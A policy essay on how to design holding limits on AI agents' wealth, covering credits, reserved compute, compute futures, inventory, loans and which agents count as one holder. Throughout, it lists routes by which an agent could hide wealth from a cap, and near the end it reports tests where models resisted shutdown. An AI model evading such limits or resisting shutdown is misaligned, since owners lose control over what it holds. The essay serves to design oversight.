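A holding limit should count an agent's assets without subtracting its debts. Accountants subtract debts to find equity, the holder's net wealth, but an agent that borrowed $50,000 and kept it in its wallet would have the same equity as before and $50,000 more to spend. Ignoring debts will sometimes be harsh, for instance on an agent that holds customers' refunds overnight before paying them out.

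A holding limit should also depart from accounting practice by counting assets that are hard to measure, using a rough figure such as the price paid if necessary. Accountants leave some of these assets out of financial statements because an estimate would be too uncertain or would cost more than it was worth. If a holding limit did the same, an agent could build up uncounted wealth by collecting them.

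### Valuing everything at cost

If wealth is measured at cost, the total is what the agent paid for everything it still has, minus the cost of whatever it has used up. Most of the figures come from receipts and suppliers' usage records. According to the IFRS Foundation, cost is simpler and cheaper to measure than current value in many situations. Some simulations that test how well AI agents run a business also value unsold stock at its purchase price.

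The main advantage of measuring wealth at cost is that an ordinary purchase leaves the total unchanged, because p and v are equal. An agent at its cap that buys $3,000 of credits is still at its cap and cannot take in more money until it uses some of them.

Wear and losses are harder to account for than used credits, which the provider meters. No meter measures how much of a computer the agent has used up, so the drafter has to set a schedule, such as deducting a third of the price each year. Accountants also write an asset down when they no longer expect to recover its full cost. Writing down the loan in the example would reduce it to $1,800 and the total to $18,300. The example keeps the loan at $2,000, and a drafter has good reason to do the same, because an agent near its cap would benefit from reporting losses.

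Valuing holdings at cost leaves out gains in value. If an agent buys a token for $500 and its price rises to $20,000, it still counts as $500. The IFRS Foundation regards current values as likely to be the most relevant for things the holder can sell separately, whereas cost suits things a business uses together to produce goods or services. The same division would work in a holding limit, with credits, reservations and equipment counted at the price paid and tokens and securities at the market price.

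Measuring wealth by cost also misses things the agent did not buy. If an agent takes its fee in computing credits, a rule that counts only money paid would record them at zero. In comparable cases accountants can use a deemed cost, which is the asset's value when the holder receives it, and a holding limit needs the same provision. A deemed cost would not help much with software that an agent writes for itself. The computing time may have cost $5 and the program may save thousands, but only a test of what the agent can do would reveal that gain.

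### Valuing everything at its value in use

Measured by value in use, each purchase is worth what the agent would otherwise have to spend, and loans and cash are worth the money the agent expects to have. The total in the example is $18,300, only $200 below cost, because the purchases are recent, their prices have not changed and the agent will use all of them.

The value in use of older holdings can differ much more from their purchase price. If the market price of GPU time doubles before the agent uses its reservation, the time it reserved for $2,000 saves it $4,000. If the agent will need only $1,000 of its $3,000 in API credits before they expire, their value in use is $1,000.

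The IFRS Foundation uses "value in use" differently, to mean the present value of the cash flows that a holder expects from an asset. The nearest measure in its Conceptual Framework to the meaning used here is current cost, today's price for an equivalent asset. But current cost would value the API credits at $3,000 even if the agent would never have replaced two-thirds of them.

Governments provide a closer comparison, because they own many useful things that bring in no money. *Elements in Financial Statements* (2023), from the International Public Sector Accounting Standards Board, defines a resource as a right to service potential, to the capability to generate economic benefits, or to both. Under this definition, a road that earns nothing can be an asset, and so can computing credits that nobody may resell.

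The IPSASB's *Amendments to IPSAS Standards* (2025) also contain a rule that a drafter could borrow. When a body checks an asset that does not generate cash for a loss of value, it uses the higher of the asset's fair value minus selling costs and its current operational value, which is roughly what the body would pay today for the service the asset can still provide. Taking the higher figure would close a gap in value in use. If an agent holds $5,000 worth of office chairs that it does not need and would never replace, their value in use is zero, even though the agent could sell them tomorrow. Under the higher-of rule, the chairs would count at their sale price minus selling costs, and the unsaleable credits would count at what they save the agent.

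Value in use takes the most effort of the five to measure, because someone has to forecast the agent's work. Agents forecast their own costs poorly, and an agent close to its cap would gain by claiming it will hardly need its credits. The value of one item may also depend on others. GPU time is little use without software and data, so any division of the benefit between them is partly arbitrary. The IFRS Foundation raises a similar objection to its own version of value in use, and doubts that it is practical for regularly revaluing assets that work in combination. Public-sector accountants have not settled the matter either. Caruana (2025), in *ED 90*, reviews the proposed follow-on changes to a measurement standard that took effect in January 2025 and identifies several areas that still look problematic.

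Cost is usually the better starting point for a limit meant to prevent misuse, with market prices for anything the agent could easily trade. This approach counts nearly everything in the example that value in use counts, and an auditor can check it against documents. Estimating value in use is worth the extra effort for a few large holdings whose price has changed a lot since the agent bought them.

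### A closed list or a general definition

The drafter also has to decide how to specify which assets count toward the limit. A closed list names them, for example USDC, EURC, deposits at two banks and credits with three cloud providers. Software can apply such a list without judgement, and the agent can tell in advance whether something it buys would count.

Any asset missing from a closed list counts as zero, including assets that did not exist when the drafter wrote the list. Credits from an unlisted provider, a new token or a new kind of reservation remain uncounted until the owner notices and amends the limit. An agent could move its money into a new kind of asset on the day it appeared.

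A general definition counts every resource whose use the agent can direct, except for named exemptions. A new instrument therefore counts as soon as the agent acquires it, whereas a closed list omits it until someone adds it. Mistakes in a general definition are also easier to notice. They tend to block a purchase that the agent needs, which the owner hears about, while mistakes in a closed list leave wealth uncounted without prompting any complaint.

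A general definition can also cover arrangements that change an agent's holdings in name only. For example, an agent might transfer its equipment to another agent the day before a count, with a right to take it back the day after. A definition that lists equipment the agent owns would not count it. Under the Conceptual Framework, accountants look at the substance of a set of contracts and can sometimes keep an asset in the holder's accounts after the holder has transferred it with a right to take it back.

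The drawback of a general definition is that people can dispute what it covers. They disagree even about what counts as a cash equivalent, a narrow concept that accountants have used for decades. IAS 7 refers to a maturity of "say, three months or less", which some read as a rule and others as an example. Companies, auditors and regulators told the IASB staff that practice varies, and raised hard cases including money market funds, credit card receivables and cash in transit.

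The staff rejected guidance for each type of instrument. They argued that two instruments with the same label can have different terms, and that someone will always have to exercise judgement. This counts against closed lists as well as general definitions. If a list named "cloud credits", people would still argue about whether a particular voucher was one.

Such disputes are harder to handle for an agent than for a company, because payment software has to determine within seconds whether a purchase would put the agent over its limit, whereas a company can argue with its auditors for weeks after the year has ended.

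A presumption can quickly settle whether a purchase counts as wealth. The IASB staff propose to presume that an investment maturing after more than three months is not a cash equivalent, unless the facts show otherwise. A holding limit could similarly presume that anything an agent pays for counts at the price paid until the owner accepts that the agent has used it up or that an exemption applies. The limit could automatically exclude payments for services that the agent consumes at once, such as a single call to a language model. This rule would overcount at first, and an owner who was slow to review purchases would delay legitimate work. It would also miss whatever the agent received without paying, so the owner would need to check statements from the agent's suppliers as well as its payment log.

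## Counting prepaid credits, reserved compute and purchased goods

A rule that counts purchases at the price paid must still account for things that expire, change in price or arrive days after payment. Computing power raises most of these problems because an agent can buy it in advance in several ways.

### Prepaid credits

Prepaid credit is a balance in the seller's account, so a cap on cash doesn't count it. A cap on running GPUs doesn't count it either, because the credit hasn't been used to run any yet.

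For credits in dollars, it is better to count the balance held with the seller than the price paid. If a seller gives $10,000 of credit for $8,000, counting the price paid would leave $2,000 of usable credit out of the total. It would also miss free promotional credit. The balance includes both, and an auditor can read it in one place. The drawback is that an agent close to its cap cannot accept a bulk discount, because the purchase would raise its total.

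Some sellers sell credits in units of use, such as calls or hours, instead of dollars. If the seller doubles its prices, $1,000 of dollar credit buys half as much, but a credit for 1,000 calls still covers all of them. Unit credits therefore protect the agent against price rises, and whoever applies a dollar limit has to convert them at the seller's current price.

The rest depends on the seller's terms for refunds, transfers and expiry. These differ between sellers, so the drafter has to read them for each service the agent uses.

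A limit against theft should count the amount the agent could get refunded within the stated time, while a limit against misuse can count the whole balance regardless of refund terms.

If the agent can transfer credit to another account, it can pay other agents with it, so the limit should treat the credit as cash. Non-transferable credit still has some cash value. An agent with $3,000 of such credit for a language model can use it to translate documents and charge customers for the translations. A seller can forbid customers to resell raw access, but it can hardly forbid them to sell what they make with it. Valuing the credit at $0 is therefore about right for a thief who has only an hour to use it, but too low for an agent that has a month.

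Expiry is harder. Take an agent with $3,000 of credit that lapses in 60 days. It normally uses $20 a day, so it will use $1,200 and lose the other $1,800. It is tempting to count only the $1,200. But if the agent began to pursue aims of its own, it could use all $3,000 in an afternoon. The only safe reason to count less than the full balance is a restriction that the seller enforces. With B as the balance, T as the number of days left and m as the most the seller allows the agent to use in a day, the agent can use at most

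min(B, m × T).

If the seller allows $40 a day, this agent can use no more than $2,400. The seller sets m, so the agent cannot lower its count by forecasting that it will be idle.

A drafter can also discourage long-term stockpiling by limiting an agent to credits that expire. If the credits lapse within 30 days, the agent has to pay full price again every month to keep a reserve it isn't using. However, the agent can still build up a large balance just before using it.

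A holding limit should list automatic refills separately. An account may show a balance of $50 while the agent has permission to refill it from the owner's card, up to $500 a month. The agent can spend up to $550 on computing that month, so the count should include the unused part of the refill allowance.

### Reserved computing time

Compute is usually reserved in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour, so a thousand GPU-hours could mean a thousand chips for an hour, or about 1.4 chips running continuously for a 30-day month.

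When the agent pays in advance, the reservation resembles a prepaid credit and can count at the price paid. With many reservations, however, the agent agrees now and pays later. Suppose it signs in November for 1,000 GPU-hours in December at $2 each, payable at the end of December. No money has left its wallet, and by the accounting test for unperformed contracts it has an asset only if the terms are better than the market's.

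Leaving this commitment out of the count is mostly harmless. The agent still owes $2,000, and any cash it saves to pay the bill already counts toward the limit. Counting the commitment too would count that money twice.

A holding limit can fail when an agent commits income it has not yet earned. An agent that earns $8,500 a month could sign a one-year contract for $8,500 of computing a month. It would then have a right to $102,000 of computing, but its counted holdings need never pass $10,000, because each month's income would go straight to the provider. A separate cap on total unpaid commitments addresses this directly and also protects the owner, who may have to pay if the agent's income stops.

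In some contracts the buyer commits to spending a certain amount in return for a lower price, but reserves no machines and takes whatever capacity is free at the time. Such a contract is worth only the discount, so an auditor needs to see the terms as well as the total. The terms also determine whether the agent can cancel or resell. A provider may allow resale for one product and refuse it for another, so an auditor can't infer a reservation's cash value from its price.

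Some owners will prefer to limit computing power directly, for example by letting an agent run at most ten GPUs at once. If on 30 November the agent is running ten GPUs and has already paid for 20,000 GPU-hours to use in December, the meter reads ten, just as it would if the agent had reserved nothing.

If the cap holds throughout December, the agent can use at most 7,440 of those hours (ten chips for 744 hours), and the other 12,560 will go to waste. The cap therefore limits how fast the agent can use its hours, but not how many it can hold. If enforcement failed for a single day, the agent could run more than 800 chips at once. It might also let other agents run jobs on its spare hours, for a fee or a favour. To limit the agent's holdings, the rule has to count all the hours reserved for future periods, whether or not anything is running today.

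Counting in hours doesn't require knowing the price, but an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one, so the drafter needs a conversion rate between chip models. Counting in dollars avoids this problem, but the drafter must decide which price to use. The table shows a reservation of 1,000 GPU-hours bought at $2 an hour, assuming that the agent needs every hour and that resale, where the provider allows it, incurs a 10% fee.

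| Situation | Cost | Value in use | Cash value, no transfer | Cash value, transfer allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price stays at $2 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $1,800 |
| Market price rises to $3 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $2,700 |
| Market price falls to $1 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $900 |
| Price at $3, 400 hours used | $1,200 | $1,800 | $0 | $1,620 |

Suppose this agent also has $8,000 of other holdings and a $10,000 cap. If the hours are counted at cost, it is exactly at its cap. If they are counted by value in use, a price rise to $3 brings its total to $11,000, which puts it over the cap without it having done anything. If they are counted by cash value and it can't transfer them, it is $2,000 under the cap.

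A limit that uses current prices needs a rule for when a price rise pushes the agent over the cap. The mildest rule would block new purchases and income until the total falls back under the cap. The limit can avoid this problem by using the purchase price for compute hours that the agent cannot sell, which is accurate enough unless prices change a great deal. It should use the market price for hours that the agent can sell, because the agent could turn the gain into cash.

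The market price is hard to find. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, has been studying contracts tied to the price of computing power. Its preliminary view, in the *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), is that buyers and sellers set most prices in opaque private deals, and that prices can vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data publishes GPU rental indexes, goes further in an announcement from the exchange operator CME Group (2026), claiming that two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for exactly the same capacity. Li has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is consistent with the CFTC's description.

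Several indexes now offer competing reference prices for compute. Compute Desk (2026) publishes a daily index for each of four Nvidia chips, based on private deals for bulk, reserved capacity. An agent that rents a few chips by the hour may pay quite a different rate. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, reports that CME and two rivals, ICE and Architect, are building contracts around different benchmarks. A holding limit should specify one index in advance, because an agent near its cap would otherwise have an incentive to cite whichever index was lowest that day.

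### Compute futures

A futures contract sets a price today for something to be bought or sold at a later date. The CFTC expects most compute futures to settle in cash at first, because delivering computing power raises practical problems. When a cash-settled contract ends, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the index, and nobody supplies any machines.

Suppose an agent agrees to a price of $2 an hour for 1,000 GPU-hours in March. If the index is at $3 in March, the agent receives $1,000 and rents the hours on the open market for $3,000, so its net cost is $2,000, or $2 an hour. If the index is at $1, the agent pays the other side $1,000 and rents the hours for $1,000, so its total cost is again $2,000.

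The contract is worth almost nothing on the day the agent signs it. The agreed price is the market price for such contracts, so nobody would pay the agent much to take over its side. Definitions based on cash value or on the price paid would both count the contract at about $0, even though it protects the agent's plans from a rise in rental prices.

The protection is imperfect. The index could rise by $1 while the agent's own provider raises its price by $1.30, leaving the agent $300 short on its 1,000 hours. A cash-settled contract also doesn't guarantee that any provider will have chips to rent. Contracts that settle by delivery would come closer to a reservation, because an agent that held such a contract until it expired would have to pay for the computing power and take it. The CFTC mentions that some contracts might instead cover a stated volume of tokens, the small pieces of text that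 language models process.

A drafter could count such a contract in at least three ways. The limit could count only the margin, which is the money traders have to deposit as security against losses. It could count the margin plus gains and losses since signing. Or it could count the full contract size, which is the number of hours multiplied by the index price. The figures below assume a margin of $300.

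| Index price | Margin only | Margin plus gain or loss | Full contract size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00, at signing | $300 | $300 | $2,000 |
| $3.00 | $300 | $1,300 | $3,000 |
| $1.80 | $300 | $100 | $1,800 |

Counting only the margin stops the agent from hiding its deposit, but it leaves out the $1,000 the agent has made when the price reaches $3. A limit on wealth should measure what the agent could withdraw if it closed the contract, which is the margin plus any gains and minus any losses. The limit should therefore count everything in the trading account. An agent can keep more there than the exchange requires, and a rule that counted only the required margin would leave the extra cash uncounted.

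Counting a contract at its full size overstates the agent's wealth. The contract doesn't give the agent $2,000 of computing unless the agent has $2,000, which the limit already counts. A bet on falling prices also has the same size as a bet on rising prices, though it does nothing to secure cheap computing. It still makes sense to cap size separately, because size determines how much the agent can lose. Losses on a bet on falling prices have no upper limit, since the index can keep rising, so an owner who wanted a small balance to limit losses would not want that contract.

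Counting gains toward a cap makes it harder for honest agents to hedge against rising prices. An agent with $10,000 can buy 5,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, but only 2,500 if the price doubles. If it had bought futures on 5,000 hours, it would gain $10,000 and could still afford all 5,000. But its cash would then be $20,000, and a $10,000 cap would make it give up half just when it needed the money. If the owner mainly wants to restrict computing power, a cap in GPU-hours fits better, because the agent could hold enough money for 5,000 hours at any price, but no more.

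American exchanges have been slower to offer these contracts than they hoped. In August 2026, CME Group announced that it would launch futures on the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips on 5 October, pending regulatory review. Each contract would cover one month's rent, or about $1,460 at $2 an hour. The CFTC published its request for comment ten days after the announcement, and Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives, Signaling Forthcoming Market Rules* (2026) gives 20 October as the deadline for replies.

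CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained about the long review and pointed out that Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events, already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In September, Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval by early October. On 23 October, Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By 29 October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). There appear to be no reports of an approval since.

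Compute futures began trading in Europe first. On 3 December Compute Desk announced that futures on its four indexes were trading on a venue in Cyprus, and described them as the first on any EU-regulated venue. They are priced in dollars and settle in cash. Only professional participants admitted as members of the venue can trade them, so few agents could use them yet. An owner who sees no need for an agent to trade futures can forbid it, which for most agents will be easier than working out how to count futures toward a holding limit.

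### Goods for resale

An agent that runs a shop turns cash into stock every week. Several research teams have built simulated shops to test AI agents, and each team had to decide how to value unsold stock.

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent $500 and one vending machine, and charged it $2 a day. They scored it on its final net worth, which included its cash, the uncollected money in the machine, and unsold products at their wholesale price. A cap on the agent's bank balance would not count the money in the machine, so the agent could stay under the cap just by collecting its takings late.

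The results also show that cash can be a poor measure of an agent's wealth. Of ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. In the richest run, the agent kept adding to its storage instead of its cash. A $500 cap on cash, checked at the end of each run, would have missed the richest agent even though it flagged a poorer one.

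These agents had no holding limit, so they did not build up the stockpile to evade one. Backlund and Petersson attribute it partly to mismanagement, because the agent ordered new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage. This mismanagement also makes the wholesale price a doubtful measure of the stock's value, since the agent might never have sold all of it.

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put one agent in charge of 20 machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. The agent pays when it orders, and the goods arrive three days later. Net assets are cash plus the unit cost of every unexpired product on the shelves, in the warehouse or in transit. Shi and colleagues point out that buying stock therefore converts cash into inventory at cost. The total changes only when the agent sells something, pays an expense or writes off stock.

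In the supermarket of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetailBench*, stock loses value as it ages. A unit that cost c and has a shelf life of L days is worth

c × (1 − a/L)

after a days, and nothing once it expires. The paper is inconsistent about goods in transit. Its description of the final score includes the value of pending orders, but its formula for net worth adds up only cash and the stock on hand.

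Here is how the three methods would value an order of 100 units at $10 each, if the agent sold none of them.

| Moment | Vending-Bench | AutoVend | RetailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for, in transit | $0 | $1,000 | $0 by the formula, $1,000 by the description |
| On arrival | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Halfway through shelf life | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| After expiry, still in stock | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

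The top row matters most for a holding limit. If goods in transit are not counted, an agent can pay for a large order the day before a count and lower its total by $1,000 until the delivery arrives. With suppliers that take weeks to deliver, it could keep much of its wealth in transit all year. The same problem arises if goods in somebody else's warehouse are not counted. A limit should therefore count goods from the moment the agent pays for them, as AutoVend does.

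It is less clear how to count goods as they age. A RetailBench-style rule would give the agent $500 of new room under the limit halfway through the shelf life, although it still had all 100 units and could perhaps sell them at full price. The discount makes more sense in a simulation, where an agent might otherwise pad its score with stale stock. Under a holding limit, the discount helps the agent by lowering its counted total. For most goods, it is better to count the full cost until the agent sells them or they expire. Somebody should check that expired goods are useless, because an agent could also gain room by declaring good stock spoiled.

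Valuing the goods at cost understates what they will bring in. Shi and colleagues assume gross margins of 30–40% on drinks and 50–60% on snacks, so stock costing $1,000 would sell for about $1,430 to $2,500. The limit misses little as a result, because it counts the profit when customers pay. Valuing stock at its retail price would count money the agent hasn't earned and might never earn.

Current agents also manage inventory poorly. The best language model in RetailBench started with 30,000 and finished with about 24,350, while a rule-based policy with access to hidden information reached more than 131,000. In AutoVend, four of the five models did worse than a simple inventory rule. A large stock of unsold goods is therefore more likely to be a mistake than an attempt to hide wealth. The limit should count the goods either way, unless the drafter has exempted working stock.

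### Equipment, data and software

Equipment differs from stock because the agent keeps it and uses it many times. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000, lasts three years and costs 50 cents an hour to power and house. If it runs without a break, it supplies 26,280 hours of compute. Renting those hours at $2 each would cost $52,560, so the GPU's value in use, after running costs, is $39,420. A limit that counts it at $30,000 misses about a quarter of that value.

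A fixed schedule can also overvalue equipment. Under a schedule that deducts a third of the price each year, the chip would count as $10,000 after two years. If newer chips had by then pushed its rental price down to $1 an hour, its last 8,760 hours would save the agent only $4,380. Counting equipment at cost, reduced on a fixed schedule, is still reasonable because the errors are moderate and the agent can't influence them.

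Unlike equipment, data can be sold and kept at the same time. An agent that buys a customer database for $2,000 might sell a copy for $1,500 and go on using the original. If the database stopped counting toward the limit at the sale, the agent's total would fall by $500, even though it still had the database and had gained $1,500. Data and software should leave the count only when the agent can no longer use them. That usually means the owner has deleted them from every place the agent can reach, which an auditor can rarely be certain of.

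An agent can convert wealth into a form the limit doesn't count by using it to make something. The agent with 1,000 GPU-hours that cost $2,000, for example, could use all of them to train a small model for its own work. A limit based on cost deducts the hours as they are used, so the agent's counted holdings fall by $2,000 and it can take in $2,000 of new income. But it now also has a trained model, which may be worth more to it than the hours were.

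When a factory turns steel into cars, its accountants move the cost of the steel into the value of the unsold cars. A holding limit can close part of the gap in the same way, by moving the $2,000 from the hours to the model. The limit would still count the model only at cost, even if it is worth more, and somebody has to know which jobs produced something that the agent kept. The agent's own labels are poor evidence of this. Storage records are better, because a trained model or a large dataset takes up space that the owner can measure.

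A small program may leave no such trace, and its cost is almost no guide to its usefulness. If an agent does 100 tasks a month at ten GPU-hours each, it needs 1,000 GPU-hours a month. A program that takes $40 of computing time to produce and cuts each task to two GPU-hours would reduce that to 200, saving $1,600 a month at $2 an hour. Counting the program at its production cost would add only $40 to the agent's total.

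The program also changes how much work every other figure in the limit represents. The agent's 1,000 reserved hours can now do work that used to take 5,000, and its credits pay for five times as much of the same work. A cap in dollars or GPU-hours does not count this increase.

An estimate of what the program saves would again depend on the agent's own forecast of its work. The market price of similar software might help where it exists, but a program that fits one agent's routine probably has no equivalent for sale.

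Owners can instead restrict what an agent carries from one job to the next. If the owner clears the agent's files after each job, the agent can't build up a library of tools, datasets and trained models. It has to make them again each time, which here costs $40 a job and delays the work. Less drastically, the owner can keep the files in a store that the owner controls and let the agent reload only approved ones. Review takes time, and a reviewer may not recognise how useful a short program is, but the owner at least has a list of what the agent has made.

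## Counting loans and money placed with other agents

An agent that lends $8,000 in cash gets a claim for $8,000. A cap on cash doesn't count the claim, so the agent can take in $8,000 of new income and ask for repayment when it next has room under the cap. Lending also costs less than most conversions because the agent doesn't have to resell anything at a discount or use up credits before they expire, although the borrower may fail to repay.

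AI agents sometimes lend to one another without being told to. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six identical agents in each of 24 simulated worlds. The agents paid a daily charge in units of energy, earned more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and dropped out if they had none left. They could transfer energy to each other, but their prompts gave them no economic strategy. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents made 86 transfers, and Zhang and Shang identified 18 loans. The agents in two of those worlds made no transfers, and the average transfer was small, about 1.6 units against a starting balance of 38. In four other worlds, where running out of energy had no consequences, the agents made one transfer and no loans. None of these agents had a holding limit, so the loans are not evidence of evasion.

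### Credit that doesn't look like a loan

An agent also extends credit when it delivers work before the customer pays. Suppose it finishes a $3,000 translation job in November and gives the customer until January to pay. The agent is owed $3,000, but it has neither received nor spent any cash, so the debt doesn't count toward a cash cap or a spending limit. An agent near its cap could therefore stay under it by inviting customers to pay late. To prevent this, a holding limit should count an invoice from the day the agent delivers the work. The drawback is that an honest agent with slow customers may reach its cap with little cash to spend.

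An agent pays a deposit up front. A GPU supplier might keep $2,000 as security until a rental ends, and the limit should count that money as the agent's until the supplier returns it. A deposit with another agent can be as informal as A asking B to look after $5,000 and send it back on request. A can still direct the use of the money, so it counts toward A's limit. It also counts toward B's, because B could spend it.

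Overpayments are harder to find. Suppose an agent owes a supplier $500, pays $5,500, and gets $5,000 back three weeks later. The payment log shows a single purchase from an approved seller. If the limit automatically excludes services that the agent consumes at once, the whole $5,500 is not counted. Comparing each payment with its invoice would reveal the extra $5,000, which the limit should count as a claim on the supplier. But a supplier helping the agent could inflate the invoice to match the payment. The refund would then be the first visible sign, so an auditor should ask for an explanation of any large refund.

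### Gross, net and consolidated counts

Suppose agents A and B each have a $10,000 cap on cash. A starts with $10,000 and B with nothing. A lends B $8,000, then earns another $8,000. A now has $10,000 in cash and an $8,000 claim on B, while B has $8,000 in cash and an $8,000 debt to A.

| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $10,000 | $8,000 | $18,000 |
| Gross assets | $18,000 | $8,000 | $26,000 |
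| Net worth (assets minus debts) | $18,000 | $0 | $18,000 |
| Consolidated count | | | $18,000 |

Both agents comply with their cash caps. Between them they have $18,000 in cash and nothing else of value. The gross sum is $8,000 too high because it includes both the money B borrowed and A's right to get it back. A consolidated count treats A and B as one holder, and a holder doesn't get richer by owing itself money. For any group,

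consolidated total = sum of members' assets − members' claims on one another.

Net worth also adds up to $18,000, but a cap on each agent's net worth would count B as having zero even though B has $8,000 to spend.

A gross cap of $10,000 on each agent would have made the loan useless to A, because its remaining $2,000 in cash and its $8,000 claim would still add up to $10,000, leaving it no room to refill. The loan would also have used up $8,000 of the room under B's cap. The gross figure is correct for each agent on its own, but adding the figures together to limit a group counts the $8,000 twice.

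The limit should therefore count each agent's assets gross. Where several agents have one owner or act together, it should also cap their consolidated total. A claim should cancel out of that total only if the total includes the borrower's assets. Otherwise, an agent could remove an $8,000 claim by naming an outside borrower as a member of its group. The group's cap should be a fixed sum, because a cap of $10,000 per member would rise with every agent the group created.

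Gross counting is too strict for loans secured by collateral. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes lending pools in which agents can deposit money and borrow against it, as long as the deposit is worth more than the loan. If a pool lends up to 75% of a deposit, an agent can deposit $10,000 and borrow $7,500. Its gross assets are then $17,500, but it can't withdraw the deposit until it repays the loan. By repeatedly depositing the borrowed money and borrowing against it, the agent could raise its gross assets towards $40,000 with only $10,000 of its own.

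For such loans, the limit can count only the part of the collateral that exceeds the debt it secures. In the first case, that is $2,500 of collateral, which with the $7,500 of cash makes $10,000. This deduction is safe when the pool's software enforces the restriction, but it would not be if the lender were another agent in the same group, which could release the collateral at any time.

### How benefit programmes count loans

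For most loans, SSI, the American benefit with a $2,000 resource limit, counts the lender's claim and does not subtract the borrower's debt. According to the Social Security Administration's *Cash Loans* (2024), the claim normally counts at the principal still outstanding, so someone who lent a relative $1,500 and got $300 back has a resource of $1,200. Any of the money the borrower still has the following month counts in full as the borrower's resource.

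A holding limit should not copy SSI's exception for loans that the lender cannot sell. Under that exception, a genuine loan counts as nothing if the law or the contract prevents the lender from selling the claim. The cash doesn't count for the lender either, because the lender can no longer use it. An agent could therefore remove $8,000 from its total by adding one sentence to the loan contract that bans resale. SSI partly makes up for this by counting the repayments as income, but a holding limit normally has no income test.

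Arizona's Medicaid agency, AHCCCS, has a different rule for loans that can't be sold. Under its *Promissory Notes Loans and Property Agreements*, such a loan is not a resource, but the agency must assess it as a transfer of wealth. Its *Loans* treats every oral loan as an uncompensated transfer until the borrower repays it in full. A holding limit can more simply count the outstanding principal, whether or not the lender could sell the loan.

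SSI also recognises an informal loan only if it is enforceable under state law and has a feasible repayment plan. In one of the Social Security Administration's examples, an adult child gives a parent $200 a month and would like it back, but tells the agency that the parent doesn't have to repay, so the agency concludes there is no loan. This test would be too narrow for agents. Two agents that reliably repay each other don't need a court, so an unenforceable promise may be worth as much to the lender as an enforceable one. The limit should count any recorded understanding that the money will be repaid, which would leave out only unrecorded favours.

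### Which agents count as one holder

Under a gross cap A gains nothing by lending to B, but it could give B the money instead. A gift leaves no claim, so A's total falls to $2,000 and it can acquire another $8,000. A has lost the $8,000 it gave away if B has aims of its own, but it has lost nothing that matters to it if B is a copy of A working towards the same end. Ten such copies with separate caps of $10,000 each could hold $100,000 between them.

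Arbel, Goldstein and Salib illustrate the problem in *How to Count AIs* with identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are each content if either gets what she wants. Anna might give her assets to Betty so that nobody can seize them to compensate for the twins' wrongs. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law has to treat these twins as one agent, but should treat twins who care nothing for each other as two. A holding limit for AI agents has to make the same distinction.

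Thin identity connects an AI agent's actions to a human principal, while thick identity groups AI systems that pursue the same coherent goals. Grouping agents by owner uses thin identity. This is the practical place to start because accounts and contracts usually name an owner, but it misses agents that work together but have different owners.

An ownership test also depends on each agent having an identifiable owner. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, assumes that a person or institution remains the legal principal even when software decides to make a payment. *The Agent Economy* (2026) instead proposes that agents have their own wallets and digital identities, independent of any human operator. The test would treat a thousand of those agents as a thousand holders.

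Grouping agents by shared goals would get closer to the real concern, but nobody can reliably tell what an agent's goals are. Arbel and colleagues point out that two instances may behave alike with different goals, or differently with the same goal. Even the meaning of "copy" is unclear, since a developer might copy only a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or also its instructions and conversation so far.

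Tests by Palisade Research, cited by Arbel and colleagues, give some indirect evidence about how models treat their copies. AI models in these tests sometimes resisted being shut down, and those that already resisted did so more often when the prompt included a statement that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The tests involved shutdown, not money, so an owner who wants to know whether two copies would pool their funds would need to test that directly.

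Financial regulators have a more workable approach, because they have to apply limits without knowing what traders really want. Position limits cap how many futures contracts a trader may hold, and a trader could evade them by opening more accounts. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) describes three grounds for adding accounts together, subject to various exemptions:

- The same person controls the trading decisions.
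- The same person has an ownership interest of 10% or more.
- Two people act together under an agreement, which may be express or implied.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation of positions* (2003) already applied position limits to people acting together as if one person held all their positions. All three of its grounds for combining positions carry over to AI agents. The third, an agreement to act together, is the most useful where agents have different owners, because an auditor can infer an unstated agreement from how money moves between them.

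The 2016 rules also made traders add up their positions in accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies", however small their stake in each, according to Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Position Aggregation Rules* (2016). This requirement looks well suited to copied agents. According to the National Law Review, CFTC staff later granted relief that in practice limits the requirement to people who use several accounts to deliberately get around the limits.

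Without that restriction, a rule about identical strategies could group unrelated agents. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) placed equal numbers of agents built on three families of language model in 24 simulated markets. Out of 1,800 decisions per family, Llama agents asked to borrow 732 times, Mistral agents 154 times and Qwen agents never. Unrelated owners who choose the same model may therefore have agents with similar borrowing habits without any agreement between them.

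But with the restriction, someone has to prove intent, which is at least as hard for an agent as for a trader. A drafter can avoid both problems with presumptions based on facts an auditor can check. An agent that another agent created belongs to its creator's group. Agents with different owners form a group if one gives the other money, or lends it money on terms no stranger would offer, such as no interest and no repayment date. The owners can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a payment was an ordinary refund.

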